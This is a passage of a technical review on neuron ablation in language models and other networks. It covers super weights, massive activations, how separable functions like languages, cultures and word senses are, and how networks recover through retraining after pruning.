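The critical neurons seem to be a fixed property of each model. The search found the same three neurons in the DeepSeek model with 16 different texts in five languages. Masking the seven neurons from Llama-3.3-70B also wrecked the earlier Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, so fine-tuning didn't change which neurons were critical.

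### What Qin and colleagues count as a neuron

According to Qin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B has more than 1.1 billion neurons, or one for every 65 parameters. These can't be hidden units in the usual sense, because the model has only about 2.4 million of those, each with about 25,000 weights.

Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, which are coordinates of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. If W is the down-projection's weight matrix, coordinate j of that vector is

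y_j = W_j1·h_1 + W_j2·h_2 + …

Masking y_j is the same as deleting a row of W, which removes every hidden unit's contribution to one coordinate. In Llama-3.3-70B, that row contains 28,672 weights, one for each hidden unit in the layer. Ablating hidden unit k is instead the same as deleting a column, which removes that unit's contribution to every coordinate.

The claim that three neurons can destroy a 72-billion-parameter model is true only in this looser sense. Masking even the 1,000 top-ranked units in the hidden layer itself raised perplexity to between 43 and 498 in the three small models.

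### One weight among billions

Losing a single weight, let alone a whole row, can severely damage some models. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Deleting the 7,000 other largest weights instead, some of them larger than that one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. *House of Cards* (2024) reports a similar contrast, in which models kept some ability to write after losing many more weights from the same matrices, as long as the critical ones were kept.

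Yu and colleagues call these super weights. They are easy to find because each produces a spike. If hidden unit k has an unusually large activation and W_jk is also large, their product dominates the sum for y_j, so a single forward pass is enough to identify j and k. Most of the models the researchers examined had no more than three super weights, all in the down-projection and usually in an early layer.

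A super weight is a connection that belongs to one hidden unit. Ablating that unit also removes the super weight, so it should be about as destructive as removing the super weight alone. In Phi-3-mini, all six super weights belong to two hidden units, but Qin and colleagues had to mask 13 neurons in the same model. The number of "critical" parts therefore depends heavily on which kind of part one removes.

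*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* provides more direct evidence about hidden units. The researchers ranked the gate-projection outputs in the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. The model's activation function maps zero to zero, so this ablates the hidden units themselves. Ablating five units was enough to cause collapse for all ten kinds of object they tested. On pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model produced only end-of-text tokens.

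In a second model, InstructBLIP, the researchers had to remove between 1,200 units (for cars) and 10,600 (for trains). They ranked these units by activation multiplied by gradient instead of activation alone, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that InstructBLIP is much sturdier. A different ranking might have found a much smaller set, because InstructBLIP's language part is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, in which Yu and colleagues needed to delete only one weight. They also found that fine-tuning left super weights in the same places in the models they checked.

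Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) conclude in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that the phenomenon is not universal, but their evidence has the same problem. They confirmed the collapse in five models using the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. In five others they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights, with no effect. This shows only that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether removing it causes collapse. Two of the five unaffected models were Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, whose instruction-tuned versions collapsed when Qin and colleagues masked four coordinates.

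Mixture-of-experts models, which split a feed-forward layer into many subnetworks and use only a few for each token, seem to have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a model depends heavily on a very small number of these subnetworks. But each subnetwork contains many neurons, so this is weak evidence about single neurons.

### Enormous activations that hardly vary

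Super weights feed coordinates that contain very large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that at most four of some 40,000 residual-stream activations at one layer of Llama-2-7B were massive. The largest was around 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in this model feeds coordinate 2533. The two studies also identify the same coordinate in Llama-2-13B.

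When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama-2-7B to zero, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. When they instead fixed the massive activations at their average values, accuracy was 68.94%.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

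| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Some models perform almost as well without their massive activations, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which. In the models where setting these activations to zero was catastrophic, setting them to their mean did no harm. An activation that a constant can replace without loss carries almost no information about the text, so practically all the damage from zero ablation is what Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than deletion.

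However, both groups inserted the mean only where a massive activation occurs, mainly at the first token. The modified model could therefore still distinguish the first token from the others, which it might not be able to do if the coordinate had the same value at every token.

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations work like biases. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them, and those tokens contribute nearly the same thing whatever the text. An attention head with nothing useful to add can therefore attend to the first token and add a nearly constant value. Without the massive activation, the head presumably could not do this.

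The massive activation explains only part of the damage from deleting a super weight. Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight of Llama-7B but restored the massive activation by hand. Average accuracy rose to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss, but perplexity was still 721. The recovery may be overstated, because the scores on two of the seven tests match the intact model's to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error. A super weight affects its coordinate at every token, so deleting it can also do harm at tokens that don't have the massive activation.

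### A broken scale

Much of the evidence suggests that the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues are part of the same phenomenon, although they argue that these neurons are not "scale outliers". The neurons are mostly in the down-projection, like super weights. Gemma-7B had by far the most extreme collapse both in their study and in that of Owen and colleagues. The noise ranking also favours coordinates with large activations, because it is based on absolute changes.

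Their own scaling experiment is even more suggestive. They multiplied the seven critical activations of Llama-3.3-70B by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| −5 | 189 |

Removing these activations was about 150,000 times worse, measured by perplexity, than reversing their sign. If they represented facts or concepts, reversing them should do at least as much harm as removing them. The model's performance evidently depends on these activations being large, and much less on their sign.

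Normalisation would produce this pattern. Before each attention or feed-forward block, Llama divides the residual vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. Suppose a vector has 2,048 entries, four of them equal to 500 and the rest to 0.2. Its root mean square is 22, so an ordinary entry shrinks to 0.009. Now remove the large entries one at a time:

| Large entries left | Root mean square | Ordinary entry after normalisation |
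|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first three removals only double the ordinary entries, but the last multiplies them by 55. Four numbers can therefore produce a sudden collapse without forming a circuit or compensating for one another. The calculation also explains why their signs don't matter, since reversing them leaves the root mean square unchanged. It is too simple to explain some other results, such as why Llama-3.3-70B was already badly impaired at a factor of 0.3.

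Qin and colleagues report three tests against this kind of explanation. The collapse was the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, which rules out rounding errors but not a change in the relative sizes of activations. Removing one normalisation layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse, but the others were still in place. Masking also changed the normalisation values by exactly zero in every layer, even though the model's output changed completely. This suggests that the values were the layers' learned weights, which masking doesn't affect, rather than measurements of activations. A better test would be to fix the critical coordinates at their means, as Sun and colleagues did.

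### Lost knowledge or broken output?

With the neurons masked, the two largest Llama-based models answered every sample question, including the capital of France and 2 + 2, with a string of backslashes. These two models and Qwen2.5-72B scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons control core language processing.

These models scored zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the required form, so their scores may not show whether they still knew anything. Two of the benchmarks are multiple choice, with four options per question in one and up to ten in the other, so a model that had forgotten everything but could still write would get some answers right by luck. For the programming benchmark, Qin and colleagues only checked whether the output contained anything recognisable as code, and for one of the mathematics benchmarks they looked for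 signs of reasoning such as "therefore" or a plus sign.

Subramanian and colleagues gave the model questions with four possible answers and recorded which answer it assigned the highest probability, so the model didn't have to write anything. Deleting two super weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model kept nearly three-quarters of its advantage over chance even though it could no longer write usable text.

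OLMo-1B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B all fell to roughly chance on the same questions, but OLMo-7B did not. A model can fail a test while still having the knowledge if its later layers can no longer use it. In Llama-2-7B, replacing zero with a constant restored all the lost accuracy. A constant can't contain the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the other weights and activations.

In models with massive activations, then, removing a few neurons collapses performance mainly because it disrupts mechanisms that every computation shares. The collapse is little evidence of how much information any one neuron holds, since removing a neuron can increase perplexity enormously even if that neuron represents no feature of the text.

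### Do more polysemantic neurons matter more?

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether neurons that carry more features have more influence on the output. They studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each. To correct for broad features being split into several, they first merged features with similar descriptions. They then counted how many merged features each neuron was connected to with a strength above 0.2. More than a third of the neurons with any such connection had only one or two, but some, which they call super-neurons, had over 500.

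They masked or amplified neurons and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards or away from the meaning of a connected feature. For a given feature, let T be the set of tokens that activate it most strongly. The score is

c = Σ P(t)·s(t, T)

where P(t) is the predicted probability of token t, and s(t, T) is the similarity between t's embedding and that of the closest token in T. The effect of an intervention is the relative change in c.

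Neurons connected to more features generally had larger effects, but masking the super-neurons had less effect than masking neurons with fewer features. Amplifying the super-neurons often had far greater effects than amplifying other neurons.

Masking and amplifying a neuron should have somewhat different effects, because masking changes its activation h by −h, whereas multiplying it by ten changes it by 9h. If the rest of the network were linear, amplifying would have nine times the effect of masking for every neuron. This difference in size can't explain why masking a super-neuron does less than masking a neuron with fewer features. Perhaps super-neurons are usually only weakly active, or each of their features is spread over so many other neurons that losing one neuron makes little difference. Gong and colleagues don't test these possibilities.

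The experiment also can't show whether polysemantic neurons matter more for performance. A large change in c may make the predictions better or worse, and a neuron can make them much worse without moving them towards any one meaning. The autoencoders cover both attention and feed-forward layers, so at least some of the "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output. Super-neurons therefore have little in common with critical neurons. A super-neuron is connected to hundreds of features, but masking it has surprisingly little effect. Zeroing a massive activation can destroy a model's performance, even though the activation's value is nearly constant.

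## Whether one function can be removed without harming others

Masking a language model's critical neurons severely damages all its abilities at once, so it reveals little about how the model stores any one of them. Removing a single ability, such as writing German, while keeping the rest would be more informative. Several studies report results of this kind, but how separate the abilities appear depends heavily on how the researchers chose which units to remove and how they averaged the damage.

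### What separability requires

To show that a set of units serves one separable function, a researcher needs to find that ablating the set damages that function more than ablating a random set does, and spares other functions. The random set needs as many units in each layer as the original set, because losing more units usually does more harm and some layers are more fragile than others.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compares the effects of disabling selected units and random ones. The researchers disabled 5,228 units that they had linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the model's total. The predicted next word then changed category, for example from noun to verb, in 41.2% of cases on average. When they instead disabled the same number of random units in each layer, the category changed in 3.6% of cases. This is good evidence that disabling the selected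 units does more damage than disabling random ones, but it doesn't show that other functions were spared, since a model with general damage would also predict words of the wrong category.

A specificity ratio measures how well an ablation spares other functions:

R = damage to the target function / average damage to the other functions

A ratio R of 1 means that the target lost no more than the others did on average. The ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, and an average can hide a large loss elsewhere. For example, when Zhou and colleagues ablated a bed detector in a scene classifier, accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points, while the other 364 classes lost roughly 0.14 points on average, so R is about 170. But bedrooms, the worst affected of those other classes, lost 15 points, and using that loss as the denominator gives a ratio of only 1.5.

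### Removing one sense of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa, who showed that shared words inflate measures of polysemanticity, also tested whether GPT-2 can lose one sense of a word and keep the other. They used 53 words with two senses each, such as "bank". They picked out neurons selective for sense A, neurons selective for sense B, "sense-blind" neurons that respond about equally to both, and random neurons, with the same number from each layer. They then fixed the 142 neurons of one group at their mean activations wherever the word occurred, and measured the change in perplexity:

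| Ablated neurons | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

For the sense-B neurons, R is 2.62/0.10, or about 26. For the sense-A neurons, R is −5.5, which has no useful meaning because removing them slightly improved the model's performance on the other sense. Ait Hou and Hwa avoid this problem by subtracting instead of dividing. On their measure, the two selective groups average 1.59 and the sense-blind group scores 0.24, which makes selective ablation 6.6 times as specific.

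Ablating random neurons lowered perplexity on sense A by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 increase from ablating the neurons selective for that sense. If the random group's results are typical of losing any 142 neurons, it makes sense to subtract them from the other groups' results. After this correction, ablating the sense-B neurons raises perplexity by 2.94 on sense B and 0.74 on sense A, a ratio of 4.0. The corrected ratio for the sense-A neurons is 5.4. Both senses still look partly separable, but the original ratio of 26 was so high mostly because its denominator happened to be near zero.

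The ablation also did not remove a sense entirely. The intact model favoured words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating the selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. Much of the information about senses is evidently outside the selective neurons, since a classifier could identify the sense from the activations of random neurons 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for selective ones.

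The advantage over the control groups also shrank in larger models. Ait Hou and Hwa used KL divergence to measure how far ablation shifted the model's probability distribution over next words. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons shifted it 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the control groups. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was only 1.2 to 2.1. Larger models may spread a sense over more neurons, so that a small set contains less of it. However, KL divergence doesn't distinguish damage to one sense from damage to both, so these factors don't measure how well the selective neurons separate the senses.

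### Languages and cultures

A language and the culture of its speakers are harder to separate, because they usually occur in the same texts. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate them for English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

For each unit, they measured p_k, the share of tokens in language k for which the unit was active. They divided each p_k by the sum of p_k over all six languages, then calculated the entropy of the resulting shares using natural logarithms.

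A unit that is active for 60% of Danish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages has an entropy of 0.64. A unit that is equally active in all six has the maximum, ln 6, or 1.79. Namazifard and Galke called the 1% of units with the lowest entropy language-specific, though a unit that is equally active in two languages and never in the others also has a low entropy, 0.69. They found culture-specific units in the same way, using texts such as proverbs, poetry and answers to surveys about values.

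On average, 56.7% of the units for a culture were not among the units for its language. Namazifard and Galke call these pure culture neurons. Setting all of a culture's units to zero raised perplexity on that culture's texts, and setting only the pure culture neurons to zero produced about 76.3% of that increase. The effects on other cultures' texts were minimal, and setting the same number of random units to zero had a negligible effect.

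These results seem to meet all three requirements, but the selection method makes the second one easy to meet. A unit has low entropy only if it is rarely active on most of the other cultures' texts, and setting an inactive unit to zero changes almost nothing. The selected units are separable, but the results don't show how much of a culture the model stores in units it also uses for other cultures, because those units have high entropy and the method leaves them out.

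For the same reason, it is no surprise that Namazifard and Galke found no culture neuron common to all six cultures. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* instead scored neurons by gradients and found some that contribute to cultural understanding regardless of the culture.

The criterion for "pure" neurons is also loose. Some of the culture texts are in the culture's own language, such as the German survey statement "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"), so a neuron that responds to German and narrowly misses the 1% cut-off for language could count as a pure culture neuron.

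### Activity is not evidence of cause

A unit can be very active for a language without affecting what the model writes in it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested how much this matters in 17 models, using English and Chinese. It ranked units by activation alone or by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much changing a unit would change the loss. Ablating units chosen by the second ranking hurt the targeted language in all 17 models, on a measure that combines both languages. But only Chinese was reliably separable on its own, and ranking by activation alone reversed this asymmetry. The results therefore support the existence of some language-specific units more strongly than any claim about which language's units are more separable.

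Counting how often a unit is active can also miss relevant units. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes units that are negative only for one language, and others that are positive for every language but at a distinctly different level for one. The entropy method misses both kinds because it only counts activations above zero. Ablation was most selective for units identified by both the entropy method and the paper's distribution-aware method.

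*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the highest ratio of disruption within a domain to disruption outside it. It covers 46 tasks and six models, and selects the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task. Ablating the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, a ratio of 44.3. The models still reasoned well but made grammatical errors. After neurons for physical reasoning were ablated, the models wrote well-formed sentences but drew wrong conclusions.

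This double result is strong evidence that broad domains are separable, because general damage would have impaired both abilities each time. It is also evidence that single language tasks are not separable from each other, because the 20.4% in the numerator is damage to language tasks other than the one the researchers used to choose the neurons.

The choice of replacement value can also change these figures, though not drastically. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, for sets of neurons chosen by one attribution method, the specificity gap was 29.4 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation.

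Ablation can also fail to reveal a function that the units carry. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) describes an experiment on Spanish grammatical gender. Its "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, so they are not units in the sense used here. Ablating the 50 coordinates ranked highest for gender caused errors in only 1% of cases, and none of these errors were the right word in the wrong gender. When the researchers instead shifted the same coordinates towards values typical of the other gender, the error rate was 49%, and in 37% of cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Presumably the remaining coordinates contained enough information about gender to compensate for the ablation, but not enough to override the shifted values.

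### Who did what to whom

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons that serve particular semantic roles. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent and the park is the location. They selected up to 20 neurons per layer whose activations helped separate the roles. This again measures the neurons' activity, not their causal effect.

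In GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained only a small output layer to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", then set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model without further training. The table shows the change in F1 on questions about agents, in percentage points:

| Model | Parameters | Agent neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 |
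| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The effect nearly disappears in the larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models represent the role in a more distributed way. Their selection method may also pick worse candidates in larger models, which this test could not detect. The trend doesn't hold for every role, since ablating neurons for time expressions such as "yesterday" caused a drop of 0.5 points in GPT-2 small but 3.9 in GPT-2 medium. These comparisons with random neurons also don't show whether ablating the agent neurons harms other roles.

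Griffiths and Musolesi also report some reversed effects, but from a different intervention. In four of their own models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, they set the neurons' weights to zero and then trained the model further on the questions. This tests whether the model needs those neurons to learn the task. Removing agent neurons lowered F1 on agents by 2.9 points in the smallest model and raised it by 14.4 in the largest. They suggest that the neurons had begun to interfere with their own role.

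One training run per model and role, with scores this low, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The largest model's F1 on agents was only 9.6% before the removal. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 500 questions, 41 of them about time. If so, the losses of 2.4 to 4.9 points that the paper treats as consistent evidence for time neurons amount to one or two answers. In the largest model, removing the time neurons also raised F1 over all roles by 1.0 point. The paper calls this interference between roles, but it would be about five answers out of 500.

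### A network with separate tasks to learn

Specialisation is clearest in networks trained on tasks designed to have separate parts. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained perceptrons with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data from 25 clusters, where each input is a list of 60 numbers. In cluster 3, for example, the third number is close to 1, and the correct output depends only on the 28th number. The network is never given the cluster's label, so it must infer both the cluster and which number to use.

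A unit counts as specialised if its weights lie almost entirely on the two numbers that matter for one cluster. If w is the unit's list of weights, its score for cluster c is

S = √(w_c² + w_{25+c}²) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the threshold is 0.9. A second score, M, measures what the unit responds to. It is the unit's average squared activation on its own cluster divided by the sum of those averages over all clusters. The researchers calculated both scores for "active" units, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance, measured by the size of a unit's weights:

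| Activation function | Active units | Specialised | Specialised units with M above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 58% | 72% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, no unit reached the threshold, so the specialisation is not due to chance. But only 10% to 42% of active units are both specialised and mostly responsive to their own cluster (the product of the last two columns).

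The scores also give a rough estimate of how much more ablating a single unit harms its own cluster than the others. The network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activations, so setting one unit to zero changes the output in proportion to that unit's activation. In a network that fits the data well, the squared error on each cluster therefore increases roughly in proportion to the unit's average squared activation there. The specialised ReLU units have an average M of 0.654. For a unit with that score, the remaining 0.346 is spread over the other 24 clusters, so ablating it should increase the squared error on its own cluster about 45 times as much as the average increase on the others.

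In a different removal experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues deleted all the inactive units, froze the rest of the hidden layer and retrained only the output weights and bias. This retraining was limited because the surviving units couldn't learn new features. The SwiGLU network kept 249 of its 4,096 units, and its error barely changed, from 0.0051 to 0.0052. The ReLU network lost only about 217 units, which together had 0.1% of the total importance, but its error rose from 0.0544 to 0.0851 before retraining and fell back to 0.0537 afterwards.

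The researchers take this as evidence that the active units are roughly sufficient, not that each one is necessary. It also doesn't test separability, because the deleted units were not those of one particular cluster.

The task favours specialisation because every input belongs to exactly one of several well-separated clusters, and there are far more units than clusters. Units still specialised in a second experiment, where 50 clusters had overlapping directions, so specialisation doesn't depend on giving each cluster its own input numbers. But a sentence in ordinary text has a language, a topic and a grammatical structure at once, and a model can reuse what it has learned about one topic for another. Even features that never occur together can end up sharing a unit. In the one-unit model of Bricken and colleagues, training favoured a unit that mixed two such features, because there were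 fewer units than features.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that units specialise early in training under idealised conditions, including very small initial weights and unlimited data. Each unit turns towards one cluster, with every cluster equally likely. With 25 clusters, 156 units are enough for a 95% chance that every cluster gets at least one. A much wider network will therefore tend to have many units per cluster. In the 25-cluster experiment, networks with SwiGLU had on average about 6 specialised units per cluster, and those with ReLU had about 24.

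### Separable sets can consist of polysemantic units

Nearly all of these experiments ablate sets of units, sometimes thousands at once. A set can be specific to one function even if none of its units is. Suppose 100 units each provide 1% of a model's German and 1% of one other function, which is different for each unit. If the effects add up, ablating the whole set removes all of the German but only 1% of each other function, a ratio of 100. Ablating any single unit removes 1% of the German and 1% of that unit's other function, a ratio of 1. The set therefore looks like a German module even though every unit in it is polysemantic.

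Testing one unit at a time avoids this problem. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a suitable method for neurons that detect German. The researchers found these neurons with sparse probes, fixed their activations at the mean and measured the increase in loss on German text. They also separated each neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later parts of the model, and searched for three-token sequences on which the indirect effect was large. This can show that a neuron has a narrower use than detecting German, such as helping to complete particular phrases. To learn whether the neuron has an unrelated second function, a researcher would also have to measure the loss on other kinds of text, and look at the worst result as well as the average.

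## Retraining a network after units are removed

Further training often repairs much of the damage that an ablation causes. The extent of the repair depends on what was removed, which weights the experimenter trains, on what data and for how long. Nearly all the published experiments remove many units or many individual weights at once, so they provide more evidence about a network's capacity for repair than about any one unit.

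### Keeping the unit out

The experimenter sets the unit's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias to zero, then trains the rest of the network. Ordinary training can move those zeros again, so a mask holds them in place. The mask m is a list with a 0 for every removed weight and a 1 for every other weight. If w is the list of weights, g the gradient and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry, each training step becomes

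g ← g ⊙ m
update w using g
w ← w ⊙ m

The first line blocks the gradient, but the last line is still needed with Adam, a popular form of gradient descent. Adam also uses a running average of earlier gradients, so it can move a weight whose current gradient is zero. An experimenter can avoid the mask by deleting the unit's rows and columns from the weight matrices, which makes the layer narrower.

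The retrained network should be compared with an intact network that has had the same extra training. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0, which falls to 1.9 after a unit is removed and the network is trained further. If the same training lowers the intact network's loss to 1.7, the removal raised the final loss by 0.2, even though the loss is lower than it was at the start.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged some of the subnetworks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts language model to imitate aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. They then froze the damaged experts and trained the others as a form of therapy. In one version, they trained the model on 70% of a benchmark and tested it on the remaining 30%. An intact model would probably improve with practice too, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the training repaired the damage.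 They also overwrote the experts' weights with random numbers instead of zeros. The damaged experts therefore still produce output, and the rest of the model has to compensate for this noise as well as replace what was lost.

### Frozen layers change the answer

Suppose a network must output x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. It has two linear hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and outputs h₁ + h₂. Removing h₁ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. Retraining only the output weight on h₂ leaves the error at 1, because h₂ contains no information about x₁. If retraining can also change the incoming weights, h₂ can become x₁ + x₂, which returns the error to 0.

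Refitting only the output weights tests whether the surviving units already carry the lost information. In the earlier network with two copies of x, they did, and a larger output weight fully repaired the damage. Training all the layers tests whether the network can relearn the information. Freezing layers can raise the lowest possible training loss but never lower it, so an experiment with frozen layers can make a unit look harder to replace than it is.

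In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) pruned models that answer questions about images. Each model has an image encoder, a language model, and a small projector that translates from one to the other. The researchers removed either attention heads and feed-forward neurons or whole layers from the language model. Training only the projector restored performance after light pruning, but not after heavy pruning. In one of the models, the projector has about 10 million of the 7 billion parameters. They conclude that light pruning mainly disturbs the match between images and text, while heavy pruning also damages the language model itself.

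Recovery also depends on the training objective. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares end-to-end training with local reconstruction, which trains each small part of a pruned language model to reproduce the output of the same part in the original model. On OPT-1.3B, local reconstruction with 1,024 text samples gave a lower perplexity than end-to-end training with 131,000. If a network fails to recover, the cause may be the retraining method rather than the loss of irreplaceable units.

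### How much repair is possible near a minimum

After training, a network's weights w are ideally at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A small change δ in the weights then raises the loss by about

½·δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes.

Let S be the removed weights and R the remaining ones. Removal forces the change δ_S = −w_S. If no other weight moves, the loss rises by

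½·w_Sᵀ·H_SS·w_S

where H_SS is the part of H that concerns only the removed weights. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, simplified this further by assuming that H is diagonal, which gives ½·Σ H_ii·w_i². That makes it quick to calculate but ignores all interactions between weights.

If the remaining weights can move by δ_R, the cost is instead

½·(w_Sᵀ·H_SS·w_S − 2·w_Sᵀ·H_SR·δ_R + δ_Rᵀ·H_RR·δ_R)

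Setting its derivative with respect to δ_R to zero gives the best adjustment, δ_R = H_RR⁻¹·H_RS·w_S. Substituting that back in leaves a cost of

½·w_Sᵀ·(H_SS − H_SR·H_RR⁻¹·H_RS)·w_S = ½·w_Sᵀ·([H⁻¹]_SS)⁻¹·w_S

The two sides are equal by a standard identity for block matrices. Hassibi and Stork (1993) derived this result for removing a single weight in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* and called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. It calculates the adjustment to all the other weights directly, without gradient descent.

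The smallest example has two weights. Let both diagonal entries of H be 1, both off-diagonal entries be c, and the removed weight be 1:

| Off-diagonal entry c | Cost if the other weight stays fixed | Best change in the other weight | Cost after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.9 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |

Retraining the other weight can repair a share c² of the damage, or 81% when c is 0.9. A large off-diagonal entry means changing either weight has nearly the same effect on the output, so one can compensate for the loss of the other. In the network with two copies of x, the off-diagonal entries equal the diagonal ones, and the formulas give the earlier results, with damage of 1/12 before retraining and zero afterwards.

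To apply this to a whole unit, let S be its outgoing weights. The unit's incoming weights belong in neither S nor R, since they no longer affect anything. Frozen weights are also excluded from R, which shrinks the term that the formula subtracts, so retraining can repair less of the damage.

Both formulas assume that the loss is bowl-shaped around the minimum, and removing many weights can take a network far outside the region where that is true. Le Cun and colleagues tested their prediction on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten postcodes. The prediction was accurate for about the first 800 deletions, or 30%, and then increasingly underestimated the damage. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in error on either the training or test data.

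Retraining can also recover less performance than the formulas suggest. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on XOR, the task of reporting whether two bits differ, until it made no errors. When they deleted either the smallest weight or the one selected by Optimal Brain Damage, gradient descent could not bring the error back to zero. When they used Optimal Brain Surgeon, which removed a different weight and adjusted the other eight, the error stayed at zero. A network this small has almost no redundant weights, so the result is weak evidence about large networks. But Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later gave theoretical reasons why retraining a heavily pruned network may make it perform worse.

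### Equal damage, unequal recovery

Psychologists were damaging networks to model brain injury around the same time that engineers were deleting weights to make networks smaller. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others had found that networks damaged by adding noise to their weights relearn quickly, and that retraining them on some items also improves their performance on others. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) asked whether these effects depend on where the network is damaged.

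Plaut's network learned to turn the spelling of 40 short words into lists of features that stood for their meanings. One set of connections carried information from the spelling to a hidden layer. Another refined a rough first guess at the meaning. Plaut removed a share of one set or the other (connections, not units), chosen so that accuracy fell to about 20% either way, and then retrained the network on half the words:

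| | Spelling connections | Meaning connections |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy after the damage | about 20% | about 20% |
| Passes needed to exceed 90% on the retrained words | more than 40 | fewer than 20 |
| Accuracy on the other words after retraining | slightly under 20% | 68% |

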